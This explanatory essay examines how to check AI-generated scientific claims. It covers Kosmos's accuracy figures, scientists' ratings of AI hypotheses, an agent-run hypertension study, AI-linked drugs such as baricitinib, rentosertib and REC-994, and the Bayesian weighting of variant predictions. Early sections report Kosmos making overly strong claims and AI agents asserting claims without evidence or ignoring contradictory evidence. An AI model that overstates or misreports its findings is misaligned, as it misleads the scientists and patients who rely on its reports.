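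The Nusrats propose a four-step checklist for auditing AI-generated claims:

1. State the claim so that evidence could show it to be false.
2. Choose a statistical test that addresses the claim directly.
3. Work out what chance alone would produce, by randomisation or simulation suited to the field.
4. Set a threshold that makes sense in the field, and class the claim as supported, refuted or inconclusive.

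The p53 claim would have failed the checklist's third step. The checklist doesn't require new data, though the Nusrats say independent datasets or experiments would be the ideal test.

### The developers' own accuracy figures

Mitchener and colleagues evaluated Kosmos on 102 statements from three reports they considered representative. Expert scientists labelled each statement as supported or refuted without seeing the code or papers behind it. The experts labelled a statement as supported if they could reproduce it with their own analysis or find backing for it in the literature.

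The experts supported 79.4% of the statements overall. They supported 85.5% of statements from data analysis (47 of 55) and 82.1% of statements from the literature (23 of 28), but only 57.9% of statements that interpreted the two together (11 of 19). With just 19 interpretive statements, the true accuracy for this type could be anywhere from about 34% to 80%.

A proposed disease mechanism or drug target is an interpretation, so the lowest figure, the one for interpretations, matters most when judging hypotheses. Mitchener and colleagues think it is low because Kosmos tends to treat statistically significant results as scientifically valuable. Their evaluators also noticed that Kosmos makes claims that are too strong.

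Errors also accumulate over a report. Kosmos typically supports each discovery with about 25 claims. At 79.4% accuracy, about five of them would be wrong, and if errors were independent, only about one discovery in 300 would have no errors. Many of these errors would be harmless, but someone has to check whether the central inference is wrong, and Mitchener and colleagues say no automated method can do this reliably.

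The evaluation had no category for claims that the evidence cannot settle. When an expert was unsure because a statement was unclear, the developers clarified it and asked for a definite verdict. "Inconclusive" would have been the right label for the p53 claim and is roughly the verdict the Nusrats gave the 12-gene score.

AI agents don't yet seem able to do this checking themselves. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes a study in which the materials scientist N.M. Anoop Krishnan and his team gave AI agents scientific tasks. The agents made claims without any evidence in 53% of the tasks, and they used contradictory evidence to change their output only 26% of the time.

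### How scientists rate AI hypotheses

*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, June 2026) is the largest study of how scientists judge AI hypotheses. It started from 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A language model extracted from each preprint the puzzle it addressed, some background and the scientists' own hypotheses. The researchers then had 26 models propose hypotheses from the puzzle and background alone.

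Bao and colleagues invited 112,101 scientists to rate five AI hypotheses about their own papers. The scientists scored each idea from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their willingness to adopt it. About 6% (6,749) took part, and 5,259 of them supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings. The team used the scientists' own hypotheses, which were not rated, only to measure how closely each AI idea resembled them.

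Scientists' willingness to adopt an idea depended most on how probable they thought it was. Each extra point for probability was associated with a 0.31-point rise in willingness, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. Scientists also preferred ideas similar to their own. When similarity was 0.1 higher, on a scale where identical texts score 1, they rated an idea 0.34 points higher for probability and 0.32 points lower for novelty.

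The scientists may have preferred hypotheses that resembled their own because of bias, or because they had already done the research and knew how their own hypotheses had fared. Resemblance to a hypothesis that succeeded is some evidence for an idea. The survey cannot separate the two explanations because nobody tested the AI hypotheses. The ratings show which ideas scientists find believable and would pursue, but not how many are true.

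Bao and colleagues also measured how often experts agree with each other, using reviews of 26,731 conference submissions. When one reviewer preferred one paper to another, a second reviewer agreed 61% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. If one paper in each pair was better and reviewers made independent errors, each reviewer would have picked the better paper about 73% of the time. This estimate is rough, partly because the scores for the two papers often came from different people. The reviewers were also judging finished papers, which contain more information than a hypothesis alone.

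AI judges did not match the scientists' ratings well. Bao and colleagues asked three models to rate the same ideas, and none reached a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists on any measure. The models gave most ideas similar, fairly high scores. A model that the researchers trained on the survey ratings did better. In 62% to 69% of biology pairs, depending on the measure, it picked the idea that a scientist had rated higher. Because it learned from the scientists' ratings, it will also have learned any mistakes they share.

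Scientists seldom propose null hypotheses, which claim that two things are unrelated or that a treatment makes no difference. All 26 models that generated the ideas proposed them even less often. Bao and colleagues attribute this to the models' training data, which contain few null results.

The shortage of null hypotheses affects which questions get asked, though a laboratory can still test and refute a positive claim. If a system almost never suggests that a popular treatment does nothing, people have to raise that possibility themselves. The survey's models included GPT-4o, o3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken, so the gap may have changed.

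### Ninety-six ideas about heart damage

A much smaller study illustrates the limits of expert ratings. In *AI-Assisted Hypothesis Generation to Address Challenges in Cardiotoxicity Research* (2025), researchers asked GPT-4o for hypotheses on five problems in research on cardiotoxicity, the heart damage that some drugs cause. A professor and two PhD students, all medically qualified, scored the 96 hypotheses from 1 to 5, then discussed them and agreed on group scores. They rated 13 hypotheses as highly novel and 62 as moderately novel. The average score was 3.85.

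The group scores don't show how sharply the evaluators disagreed. They gave 3, 1 and 4 to the hypothesis that single-cell RNA sequencing can reveal how differently cells respond to toxic drugs, and settled on 2. A proposal to study chemical marks on DNA received the same individual scores, but the group settled on 3.

The researchers also measured novelty by counting publications, but the count depended heavily on the search terms. A search for "single-cell RNA sequencing" and "cellular response" returned 7,125 papers, most of which may have nothing to do with the heart. A search for "machine learning", "multi-omics" and "toxicity prediction" returned none, although other researchers may have described the same idea in different words.

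Some of the highly rated ideas were barely hypotheses. The evaluators gave a 4 to the idea that machine-learning models can predict cardiotoxicity by combining several kinds of molecular data. It doesn't specify a drug, measurement or level of accuracy, so it's hard to see what result would disprove it. The evaluators were more critical of GPT-4o's detailed plans for five of the hypotheses, and often found the experiments too ambitious. Nobody ran the experiments, so this study, too, cannot show whether the higher-rated ideas were better.

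### Who counts as having hypertension

*NVAITC AI Scientist* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that NVIDIA built so that an AI agent could analyse protected patient data without access to individual records. The team used it at a hospital in Taiwan for a genome-wide association study of hypertension in 286,422 people. This type of study looks for DNA variants that are more common in people with a condition than in people without it.

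The agent first classified people by their blood-pressure readings, while the genetics experts used diagnosis codes and prescriptions. They disagreed about 3,950 of the 56,833 people both had labelled. In each disagreement, the agent had labelled the person hypertensive and the experts had not. The researchers asked the agent to check prescriptions, and it found blood-pressure drugs in the records of only 125 of the 3,950. They then told it to remove the others from the hypertension cases and repeat the analysis.

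The agent wasn't necessarily wrong about these people, since nearly three-quarters had readings above 140/90, a common threshold for hypertension. Some may have had untreated hypertension, and others may have been anxious or ill on the day. The right definition depends on the study's purpose, so someone who knows how the hospital creates its records has to choose it. Huang and colleagues report that checking the definition took more of their attention than the statistical analysis did.

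A coding error earlier in the project was much easier to detect. The agent had coded healthy people as 0 and people with hypertension as 1, but the statistics program reads 0 as missing data, so the analysis excluded everyone. The agent found and corrected this mistake itself. With a questionable definition of hypertension, the program still produces normal-looking results.

After the correction to the patient groups, the agent's analysis found the same well-known hypertension genes as the experts' analysis. This shows that the pipeline works, but it's a weak test of the case definition. The strongest signal, near *FGF5*, had a p-value of about 10⁻⁷⁰. If all 3,950 disputed people had been healthy and stayed among the agent's original 109,782 cases, the p-value would have risen only to roughly 10⁻⁶⁵.

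The published counts also make it hard to tell how independent the two analyses were, because they don't establish that the experts and the agent defined their groups separately. The paper attributes 109,782 cases and 176,640 controls to the experts' definition, but these are also the totals of the agent's first labels. The corrected groups of 81,076 cases and 148,513 controls match the numbers of people whom the agent had labelled and the experts had not. A mix-up in the tables might explain these matches.

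### Which errors each check can catch

| Check | Errors it can catch | Errors it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Judging plausibility | Conflicts with established knowledge, unsuitable data, impractical experiments, ideas that others have already tried | Believable claims that are false, mistakes in the code |
| Re-running the analysis | Coding mistakes, invented results, and patterns that random genes would match if the check includes a null comparison | Faults in the data, definitions that both analysts share, patterns peculiar to one dataset |
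| Testing on new data | Chance findings and quirks of the original dataset | Biases common to both datasets, and mistaken claims about cause unless the test is an experiment |

Re-running an analysis on the same data can closely reproduce the results without showing that the conclusion is right. In one of the developers' tests, Kosmos analysed small molecules in the brains of cooled mice. Its estimates for the top 15 molecules matched those of the original researchers almost perfectly (R² = 0.998), which was expected because both used the same measurements. Kosmos also claimed to rule out one of the two routes by which the brain could have made more nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Mitchener and colleagues point out that such a claim needs measurements over time, but the data captured a single moment.

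A knowledgeable reader can catch errors of this kind. Kosmos also proposed that a DNA variant protects against type 2 diabetes by changing how a protein called ATF3 regulates genes in the pancreas. Part of its evidence was a statistical link between ATF3 and two nearby genes (p = 0.042), but that link came from a database entry on GM12878, a cell line derived from blood, not the pancreas. Kosmos had also looked for links to 12 such proteins. Unless the p-value was corrected for the number of tests, 12 independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one false positive 46% of the time. In this case and in the hypertension study, knowing where the data came from was more useful than a general sense of plausibility.

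Mitchener and colleagues tested some of Kosmos's claims on new data. Kosmos had proposed that neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a brain region that Alzheimer's disease affects early, lose enzymes called flippases with age. Without these enzymes, a molecule that marks cells for removal may appear on the neurons' surface. The developers' analysis agent supported the claim in all five runs on the original mouse data and in all five on mouse data from another laboratory, where the changes were smaller. It also supported the claim in four of five runs on data from people with Alzheimer's disease.

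The second mouse dataset and the human data are much better evidence than the repeated runs on the original data, since a quirk of one dataset is unlikely to recur in the others. But the checks were less independent than the data, because they used the same kind of analysis agent as Kosmos, and the developers' instructions told the agent which conclusion to test. Showing that flippase loss causes neurons to die would require an experiment that changes flippase levels.

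New data must also test the specific claim. Kosmos generated the hypothesis that in Alzheimer's disease, the decline of certain proteins in the mesh between cells speeds up after the protein tau begins to accumulate in a neuron. In a separate dataset, the developers found that the genes for these proteins were less active in neurons with tangles of tau than in neurons without them. The result supports a decline, but comparing two groups of neurons cannot show when the decline sped up.

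## What happened when machine-proposed drugs reached patients

Researchers have tested the proposals of Co-Scientist, Robin and Kosmos only in cells, organoids and datasets. Earlier systems contributed in different ways to three drugs that went on to trials in patients: baricitinib for COVID-19, rentosertib for a lung disease and REC-994 for a disorder of the brain's blood vessels.

| Drug | What the software contributed | What existed before | Status |
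|---|---|---|---|
| Baricitinib | Linked the disease to cell processes and found 16 approved drugs that act on them | An arthritis drug with a known dose and known risks | Approved for COVID-19 in 2022 |
| Rentosertib | Ranked the target protein and generated the molecule | No use in patients | Phase 3 under way |
| REC-994 | Measured in microscope images which compounds made diseased cells look healthier | A known antioxidant, tempol | Abandoned in 2025 |

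### Baricitinib and the knowledge graph

A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as links, such as "this drug inhibits this protein". BenevolentAI, a London drug-discovery company, had built one from dozens of biomedical databases and from links its software extracted from papers. In January 2020 the graph held little about the new coronavirus, so the software extracted about 40,000 more links from recent papers. *Expert-Augmented Computational Drug Repurposing Identified Baricitinib as a Treatment for COVID-19* (Smith, Oechsle and colleagues, 2021) describes the search the company then carried out.

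They started with 556 human proteins that the graph linked to the virus, and used an algorithm to sort the interactions between them into clusters. One small cluster involved clathrin-mediated endocytosis, in which a cell folds its outer membrane inwards and takes in whatever is attached to it. The researchers suspected that the virus entered cells this way, so they added more proteins involved in endocytosis. They also added proteins involved in inflammation, because an overactive immune response causes much of the damage in severe COVID-19. They then searched the graph for approved drugs that act on both processes and found 16.

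The researchers chose among the 16 drugs by comparing the concentration each would need with the concentration it reaches in patients' blood. To block viral entry, a drug had to inhibit AAK1, an enzyme that regulates endocytosis. Baricitinib binds AAK1 at about 13 nanomolar (nM) in a test without cells. It is two to five times less potent inside cells, so it would need 26 to 66 nM there. A normal dose produces a peak of about 68 nM of free drug in the blood. Fedratinib, another candidate, would need at least 1,000 nM but reaches only 170 nM. Smith and colleagues concede that this method is not very accurate.

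The search took 48 hours. Richardson, Griffin and colleagues published the proposal as a letter in *The Lancet* on 4 February 2020, titled *Baricitinib as potential treatment for 2019-nCoV acute respiratory disease*. The graph made such a fast search possible, but people decided what kind of drug to look for, which cluster to pursue and which candidate to put forward.

Baricitinib is also the success that people remember. A hit rate for knowledge graphs would have to include the 41 approved drugs that, as Smith and colleagues mention, another team's graph suggested for COVID-19. The steroids on that list had some benefit, and hydroxychloroquine generally had none. As far as Smith and colleagues knew, nobody had tested the rest in randomised trials.

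### What doctors knew before the trials

Baricitinib inhibits Janus kinases (JAKs), enzymes that relay inflammatory signals inside immune cells. Doctors already used it for rheumatoid arthritis, so the researchers did not need a phase 1 trial to find a tolerable dose. They also knew that its main danger was infection. Some clinicians doubted that an immunosuppressant was a sensible treatment for a severe infection, according to the medical news site the limbic, and one pointed to a raised risk of respiratory infections and reactivated tuberculosis. According to ContagionLive's *Arguing the Case for Clinical Testing of Baricitinib for COVID-19*, rheumatologists in Lombardy worried that the drug would disrupt interferon, part of the body's defence against viruses.

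These objections were reasonable, and they couldn't be resolved with the arthritis data. People with arthritis take baricitinib for months or years, usually without a serious infection, while COVID-19 patients would take it for up to two weeks when acutely ill.

Laboratory work supported the proposed mechanism. *Mechanism of baricitinib supports artificial intelligence‐predicted testing in COVID‐19 patients* reports that the drug bound AAK1 and two related enzymes and reduced infection in clusters of human liver cells, at concentrations seen in patients. The researchers also gave it to a few people with pneumonia, who recovered. But many such patients recover anyway, and the researchers called for randomised trials. Two studies then matched treated patients with similar untreated ones, and Smith and colleagues put the reduction in deaths at 40% to 60%.

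### What three trials added

| Trial | Patients | Main endpoint | Result on main endpoint (95% interval) | Deaths within 28 days (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTT-2 | 1,033 | Time to recovery | 7 days against 8; recovery rate ratio 1.16 (1.01 to 1.32) | 5.1% against 7.8%; hazard ratio 0.65 (0.39 to 1.09) |
| COV-BARRIER | 1,525 | Need for high-flow oxygen or ventilation, or death | 27.8% against 30.5%; odds ratio 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08) | 8% against 13%; hazard ratio 0.57 (0.41 to 0.78) |
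| RECOVERY | 8,156 | Death within 28 days | 12% against 14%; rate ratio 0.87 (0.77 to 0.99) | Same as main endpoint |

The US National Institutes of Health ran the ACTT-2 trial, in which every patient received the antiviral remdesivir and half also received baricitinib. Baricitinib shortened recovery by a day overall. Among patients on high-flow oxygen or a ventilation mask, median recovery time was 10 days with baricitinib and 18 days without it. Smith and colleagues also report a 35% reduction in deaths, but the confidence interval includes no effect, so the trial did not establish that baricitinib saves lives.

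On 19 November 2020 the FDA authorised emergency use of baricitinib, only together with remdesivir and only for hospital patients who needed oxygen or ventilation. *Current Status of Baricitinib as a Repurposed Therapy for COVID-19* describes similar limits and notes that experts did not recommend the drug alone outside trials.

By then, doctors were giving many patients steroids, which also suppress inflammation, and ACTT-2 could not show whether baricitinib added any benefit to steroids. COV-BARRIER, a trial sponsored by the drug's manufacturer, Eli Lilly, addressed this question because 79% of its patients were taking steroids. The trial missed its main endpoint, but fewer patients died on baricitinib (62 of 764) than on placebo (100 of 761). In such cases, statisticians usually treat the other favourable results as findings that need confirmation. In July 2021 the FDA dropped the requirement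 to combine baricitinib with remdesivir.

The RECOVERY trial, which the University of Oxford ran in British hospitals, confirmed the benefit. Patients received usual care with or without baricitinib, and 95% were on steroids. The drug reduced deaths by 13%, preventing about one death for every 80 patients treated. Eight earlier trials of JAK inhibitors had together suggested a 43% reduction, which fell to 20% when RECOVERY's results were added. The earlier trials may have overestimated the effect, as small trials with striking results often do. But RECOVERY's patients also had better care to begin with, since nearly a quarter were already receiving tocilizumab, another effective immune drug.

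The trials also addressed the safety objections for short courses. *Oral antiviral treatments for COVID-19* reports that baricitinib with standard care had a similar safety profile to standard care alone. The FDA gave the drug full approval on 10 May 2022, 27 months after the *Lancet* letter.

None of this shows why the drug works. Three of the original proposers, writing with a fourth author in *The AI-Assisted Identification and Clinical Efficacy of Baricitinib* (Richardson, Robinson and colleagues, 2022), note that the amount of virus is often already falling when patients reach hospital. They add that only anti-inflammatories have been shown in randomised trials to reduce deaths among hospital patients. Baricitinib's benefit may therefore come mostly from JAK inhibition, which doctors already knew about, and little from the antiviral effect, which was the more original part of the proposal.

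Smith and colleagues think baricitinib's antiviral effect does contribute to its benefit. They cite ACTT-4, a trial that compared baricitinib with the steroid dexamethasone in patients who all received remdesivir. The trial stopped early because it was unlikely to find a difference. They speculate that baricitinib's antiviral effect shows only when remdesivir is absent, but the trials they compare differ in too many other ways to test this. A better test would compare baricitinib with a JAK inhibitor that does not inhibit AAK1.

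### Rentosertib's small trial

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis progressively scars the lungs, and existing drugs slow the decline but don't reverse it. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used software called PandaOmics to rank possible drug targets and chose TNIK, a protein involved in the signals behind scarring. Another program, Chemistry42, then generated molecules to block it. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, these molecules were designed from the structure of part of TNIK to form hydrogen bonds at one point and fill a deep pocket nearby.

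*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took roughly 18 months to get from target discovery to a preclinical candidate. It also reports animal studies and a phase 1 trial of rentosertib in 78 healthy people. Unlike baricitinib, rentosertib had never been used in patients, so the company had to establish even a tolerable dose from scratch.

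The phase 2a trial lasted 12 weeks and enrolled 71 patients in China. Investigators randomly assigned them to placebo or one of three regimens: 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day. Patients continued their usual medicines. The main endpoint was safety. A secondary endpoint was lung function, measured as forced vital capacity (FVC), the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath.

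In the 60 mg group, FVC rose by an average of 98.4 mL (95% interval 10.9 to 185.9). In the placebo group it fell by an average of 20.3 mL (95% interval for the change −116.1 to 75.6), a difference of about 119 mL between the groups. Combining the two intervals gives a range of roughly −10 to 245 mL for that difference. This range narrowly includes zero, so the result is encouraging but does not establish that rentosertib works.

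Choosing the best of three doses also makes a result look better. If the drug did nothing at any dose, the best result would still come out nearly 40 mL above the true average, given groups of about 18 people and this much variation. Insilico describes the results as a dose-dependent trend, which would be harder to explain by luck, but with so few patients per group a trend can also arise by chance.

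Adverse events occurred in 72% of patients on 30 mg once a day, 83% of those in each of the other two treatment groups and 71% of those on placebo. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment. Only 54 patients took the drug, so a serious harm that affected one person in 100 would more likely than not have been missed.

Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) describes a larger trial in which 320 patients will receive rentosertib or placebo for 52 weeks, long enough to see whether an early gain lasts. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that the trial involves 47 centres in China and that its main endpoint is the yearly rate of decline in forced vital capacity (FVC).

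Investigators dosed the first patient in September 2026. In Insilico Medicine's announcement (2026), lead investigator Zuojun Xu estimates that approval would take three to four years under favourable conditions. The company calls this the first phase 3 trial of a drug driven by generative AI, though that depends on which other drugs one counts. Xu also says nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before. If so, TNIK is a more original target than baricitinib's, but there was also less independent evidence that blocking it would help patients.

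### REC-994 and the signal that faded

Cerebral cavernous malformations are clusters of thin-walled blood vessels in the brain that can leak, causing seizures and strokes. Some patients inherit a fault in the gene *CCM2*. Researchers at the University of Utah switched off this gene in human blood-vessel cells, which changed how the cells looked. They then treated the cells with about 2,100 known drugs and other compounds, and used software to measure features in the microscope images and find compounds that made the cells look healthy again.

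This kind of screen needs no theory about how a drug works, so it can find drugs nobody would have guessed. But it assumes that a cell that looks healthier is healthier in the way that matters to a patient. After further tests, two compounds reduced the number of lesions in mice by about half. One was tempol, which neutralises reactive oxygen molecules. Members of the team founded Recursion, which developed tempol as REC-994.

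In Recursion's phase 2 trial, 62 patients took 200 mg, 400 mg or placebo for 12 months. In September 2024 the company announced that the trial had met its main endpoint, safety. Brain scans showed that total lesion volume had shrunk in half of the patients on 400 mg, compared with 28% of those on placebo. With about 20 patients per group, a difference at least that large in either direction would occur by chance about one time in five. Patients and doctors reported no improvement in symptoms.

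Most patients then continued in a longer study. In May 2025 Recursion ended the programme because the longer-term data did not confirm the trend on the scans and showed no improvement in how patients functioned. *AI in Drug Discovery* also reports that the drug had limited efficacy and links this to the company's restructuring. The review *Cerebral cavernous malformations* lists the phase 2 trial as complete but without reported results, so outside researchers have had to rely mostly on the company's account.

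Stopping was sensible given the evidence. The phase 2 trial would still count as a success in a tally of trials that met their main endpoint, even though it gave no convincing sign that patients benefited.

### Success rates across many drugs

The most recent figures come from IQVIA, a health-data company. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75% of AI-enabled programmes at small biotechnology companies succeeded in phase 1 over the latest three-year period. He describes this as substantially better than the rate for comparable programmes without AI, but his summary doesn't give that rate. The two groups did about equally well in phase 2, and too few programmes had completed phase 3 to analyse.

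IQVIA counted only programmes that it could verify had used AI. Most had used it to design a molecule against a known target. A smaller share had used it to find the target, and some only to choose the disease or the patients. Roland acknowledges that the sample is relatively small. Industry-wide success rates did not change from the previous year.

An older and more widely cited count covers "AI-native biotechs", a term Meier, Markey and van Langen use in *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*. According to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, Jayatunga and colleagues searched the pipelines of more than 100 such companies and found 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015. The compounds included AI-designed molecules, existing drugs repurposed by AI, vaccines, and compounds aimed at targets AI had found.

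| Phase | Successes in Jayatunga and colleagues' count | Rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 21 of 24 | 87.5% | 68% to 97% |
| Phase 2 | 4 of 10 | 40% | 12% to 74% |

The choice of comparison affects how good these rates look. In an analysis reported in BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*, the investment-data firm PitchBook compares the 40% success rate in phase 2 with an industry average of 29%. But if the true rate were 29%, ten drugs would still produce four or more successes about a third of the time. For phase 1, PitchBook gives an industry average of 40% to 65%, while *Reproducibility and Statistical Methodology* (2026) gives FDA figures of about 70%.

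PitchBook suggests that the high phase 1 success rate may reflect better choice of targets. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains it more convincingly by noting that phase 1 mainly tests whether a molecule is safe and behaves well in the body, while phase 2 tests whether acting on its target helps patients. If AI were choosing better targets, the improvement should appear in phase 2, but neither count clearly shows one there.

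Even the phase 1 advantage may not come from AI. Bender and colleagues, whose criticism appears in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, argue that most AI-derived programmes address familiar biology and chemistry, which carry less risk of safety problems. Repurposed drugs could raise the phase 1 success rate further, since doctors often already know a tolerable dose. A fair comparison would match programmes by target, type of molecule and earlier use in people. The 2026 IQVIA analysis matched companies by segment and size, which is an improvement but doesn't account for these differences.

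BenevolentAI's record shows why a few well-known successes are a poor guide. Its proposal for baricitinib succeeded, but *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that the company later cut its workforce after its own lead drug failed.

### Whether a trial makes the origin irrelevant

The argument that only the evidence matters, regardless of how a drug was proposed, is most persuasive once the drug has been through a proper trial. *Mechanism-aware and safety-validated AI for drug repurposing* supports much of this argument. It argues that a computer's prediction can justify prioritizing a drug, but that independent testing should decide whether the drug progresses.

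For baricitinib, the argument is largely right. A doctor deciding whether to give it to a hospital patient in 2022 had randomised evidence from nearly 11,000 people in the three trials. The knowledge graph added nothing to that evidence, since the death rates in RECOVERY would have been the same even if the graph-based reasoning had been entirely wrong.

The argument is weaker when there is only one trial. If a phase 3 trial has a 90% chance of a positive result for a drug that works and a 2.5% chance for one that doesn't, a positive result multiplies the odds that the drug works by 0.9 / 0.025 = 36, by the same calculation used earlier for laboratory assays.

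| Share of drugs entering phase 3 that work | Share that work after one positive trial | Share that work after two independent positive trials |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 94% | 99.8% |
| 5% | 65% | 98.6% |
| 1% | 27% | 93% |

A drug's source affects how convincing a positive trial result is if some sources send many more ineffective drugs into trials than others. *Reproducibility and Statistical Methodology* suggests that the more exploratory approach of data-driven research in general could lower the share of true hypotheses among those that reach trials. The counts by IQVIA and by Jayatunga and colleagues show no sign of this for AI-originated drugs, which seem to pass phase 2 about as often as others. If that holds up in larger samples, a positive phase 3 result should be about as convincing for an AI-originated drug as for any other. Even if it doesn't, the source would make little difference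 after a second independent trial.

The chance of a false success also grows with the number of trials. If companies ran 20 such trials of drugs that did nothing, the chance that at least one would look successful would be about 40%. Software that makes drug candidates cheaper to produce could lead to more trials, although each trial is still expensive. Readers can account for the number of trials only if companies register every one and publish the failures, so missing results for a drug like REC-994 also make it harder to judge other drugs' successes.

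A trial also tests a drug at a particular dose in particular patients, not the explanation that led researchers to try it. RECOVERY's result supports giving baricitinib to hospital patients with COVID-19, but not giving it early in the infection to keep the virus out of cells, since that use would depend on the unproven antiviral effect. Anyone who wants to use a drug at doses or in patients its trials didn't cover needs to know which parts of the original reasoning researchers have tested separately.

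A successful drug is only slight evidence for the method that proposed it. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* treats rentosertib's progress into clinical trials as validation of the approach behind it. But REC-994 also entered clinical trials, and met its phase 2 safety endpoint, before Recursion dropped it. *Computer-aided drug discovery* warns that such programmes are not evidence that AI improves clinical success rates. Success in phase 3 would be good evidence for rentosertib and for TNIK as a target, but to judge PandaOmics, researchers would also need to know how its other highly ranked targets fared.

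## How genetics laboratories weigh computer predictions about variants

Rentosertib and REC-994 each needed their own trials because nobody knew in advance how often such proposals succeed. Genetics laboratories can't study every DNA variant that thoroughly. Clinical testing has revealed millions of variants, and for most of them the only evidence about their effect is a score from a computer program. Researchers therefore test the program on variants whose effects are known and work out how much a given score should count as evidence. Laboratories then give that score the same weight in every later case.

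### The clinical question

A laboratory that sequences a patient's DNA finds many variants, places where the DNA differs from a reference sequence, and has to decide whether any of them causes disease. Missense variants, which swap one amino acid in a protein for another, are especially hard to judge because the swap may ruin the protein or make no difference. *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors* (Chen, Fayer and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 90% of the missense variants in ClinVar, a public database of classifications, are of uncertain significance. Doctors can't use a variant of uncertain significance to guide treatment.

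If a laboratory wrongly classifies a harmless variant as disease-causing, the patient may receive unnecessary treatment, and relatives without the variant may stop having check-ups they need.

Most laboratories follow joint rules from the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) and the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP). *Standards and Guidelines for the Interpretation of Sequence Variants* (Richards, Aziz and colleagues, 2015) defines five classes: pathogenic (disease-causing), likely pathogenic, uncertain significance, likely benign and benign. "Likely" means more than 90% certainty, a threshold Richards and colleagues admit is arbitrary.

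The rules assign each type of evidence a strength and list the combinations that are enough for each class. For example, one strong and one moderate piece of evidence make a variant likely pathogenic. Computer predictions counted only as "supporting" evidence, the weakest level, and a laboratory could count them only once per variant, however many programs agreed. Laboratories could not classify a variant on predictions alone. Richards and colleagues urged caution because most programs were only 65% to 80% accurate on known disease variants and tended to call too many variants damaging. The programs also relied on similar inputs, such as how little an amino acid has changed during evolution, so their agreement was not independent confirmation.

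### The rules as odds

The 2015 rules used words, not numbers. In 2018, Tavtigian, Greenblatt and colleagues, in *Modeling the ACMG/AMP Variant Classification Guidelines as a Bayesian Classification Framework*, showed that most of them fit a simple calculation:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the evidence occurs with pathogenic variants than with benign ones. The factor of 8 given earlier for a laboratory assay was calculated the same way. Tavtigian and colleagues assumed a 10% probability that a variant is pathogenic before considering the evidence (the prior probability), because a test of several relevant genes might find about ten variants, of which perhaps one is the cause.

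They then needed a likelihood ratio for each strength of evidence. The 2015 rules often allow two pieces of evidence at one level to replace one piece at the next level up. Since likelihood ratios multiply, each level's ratio must be the square of the one below. If very strong evidence has a ratio of c, then strong evidence has the square root of c, moderate evidence the fourth root and supporting evidence the eighth root.

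The value of c can be calculated from one of the rules, that a strong and a moderate piece of evidence together should bring a variant to a 90% probability of being pathogenic, the threshold for "likely pathogenic". The odds must therefore rise from 1:9 to 9:1, a factor of 81. Together, the two pieces of evidence multiply the odds by c^(1/2) × c^(1/4) = c^(3/4). Setting this equal to 81 gives c = 81^(4/3), or about 350, the value that Tavtigian and colleagues used.

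| Strength | Example from the 2015 rules | Likelihood ratio | Probability after this evidence alone, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very strong | The variant stops production of a protein whose loss causes the disease | 350 | 97.5% |
| Strong | A well-established laboratory test shows damage to the protein | 18.7 | 68% |
| Moderate | The variant is absent from population databases | 4.3 | 32% |
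| Supporting | Computer programs predict damage | 2.08 | 19% |

Suppose a patient with an inherited heart disease has a missense variant, and the laboratory's only evidence is a computer prediction of damage. Under the original limit, the prediction raises the probability that the variant is pathogenic from 10% to 19%, so the variant remains classified as uncertain. A reliable laboratory test showing damage would by itself raise the probability to 68%, which is still uncertain. If the variant were also absent from population databases, the test result (strong evidence) and the absence (moderate evidence) would together raise the probability to 90% without the prediction.

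The committee that wrote the 2015 rules had not considered Bayes' rule, so the close fit between the two is reassuring, but it isn't perfect. Two strong pieces of evidence give a 97.5% probability that a variant is pathogenic. The rules classify such a variant as pathogenic, although Tavtigian and colleagues set the threshold for that class at 99%. One very strong and one moderate piece of evidence give 99.4%, but the rules classify that variant as only likely pathogenic.

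The calculation can also combine conflicting evidence, whereas the 2015 rules classified variants with such evidence as "uncertain" by default. If two strong pieces of evidence suggest that a variant causes disease and a computer prediction at the supporting level suggests that it doesn't, the probability that it causes disease is still about 95%.

### How a score earns its weight

Experts set the supporting level by judgement, and it treated a borderline score the same as an extreme one. ClinGen, a consortium that develops standards for interpreting genetic variants, replaced that judgement with measurements. In *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification and ClinGen recommendations*, Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues (2022) calibrated 13 programs by working out what each score implies about the probability of disease.

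The researchers started with missense variants that ClinVar listed in December 2019 as pathogenic, likely pathogenic, benign or likely benign. They removed common variants, those with conflicting or unreviewed classifications and, where they could, those that developers had used to train the programs. This left 11,834 variants in 1,914 genes. For each score a program produced, they took at least 100 of these variants with similar scores and calculated what share were pathogenic.

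That share would be too high for ordinary use because ClinVar contains a larger proportion of pathogenic variants than people's DNA does. Pejaver and colleagues estimated that 4.41% of rare missense variants in disease genes are pathogenic, and weighted the benign variants to match. To allow for chance, they used the cautious 95% confidence bound. A score qualified for a level of evidence only if every more extreme score did too.

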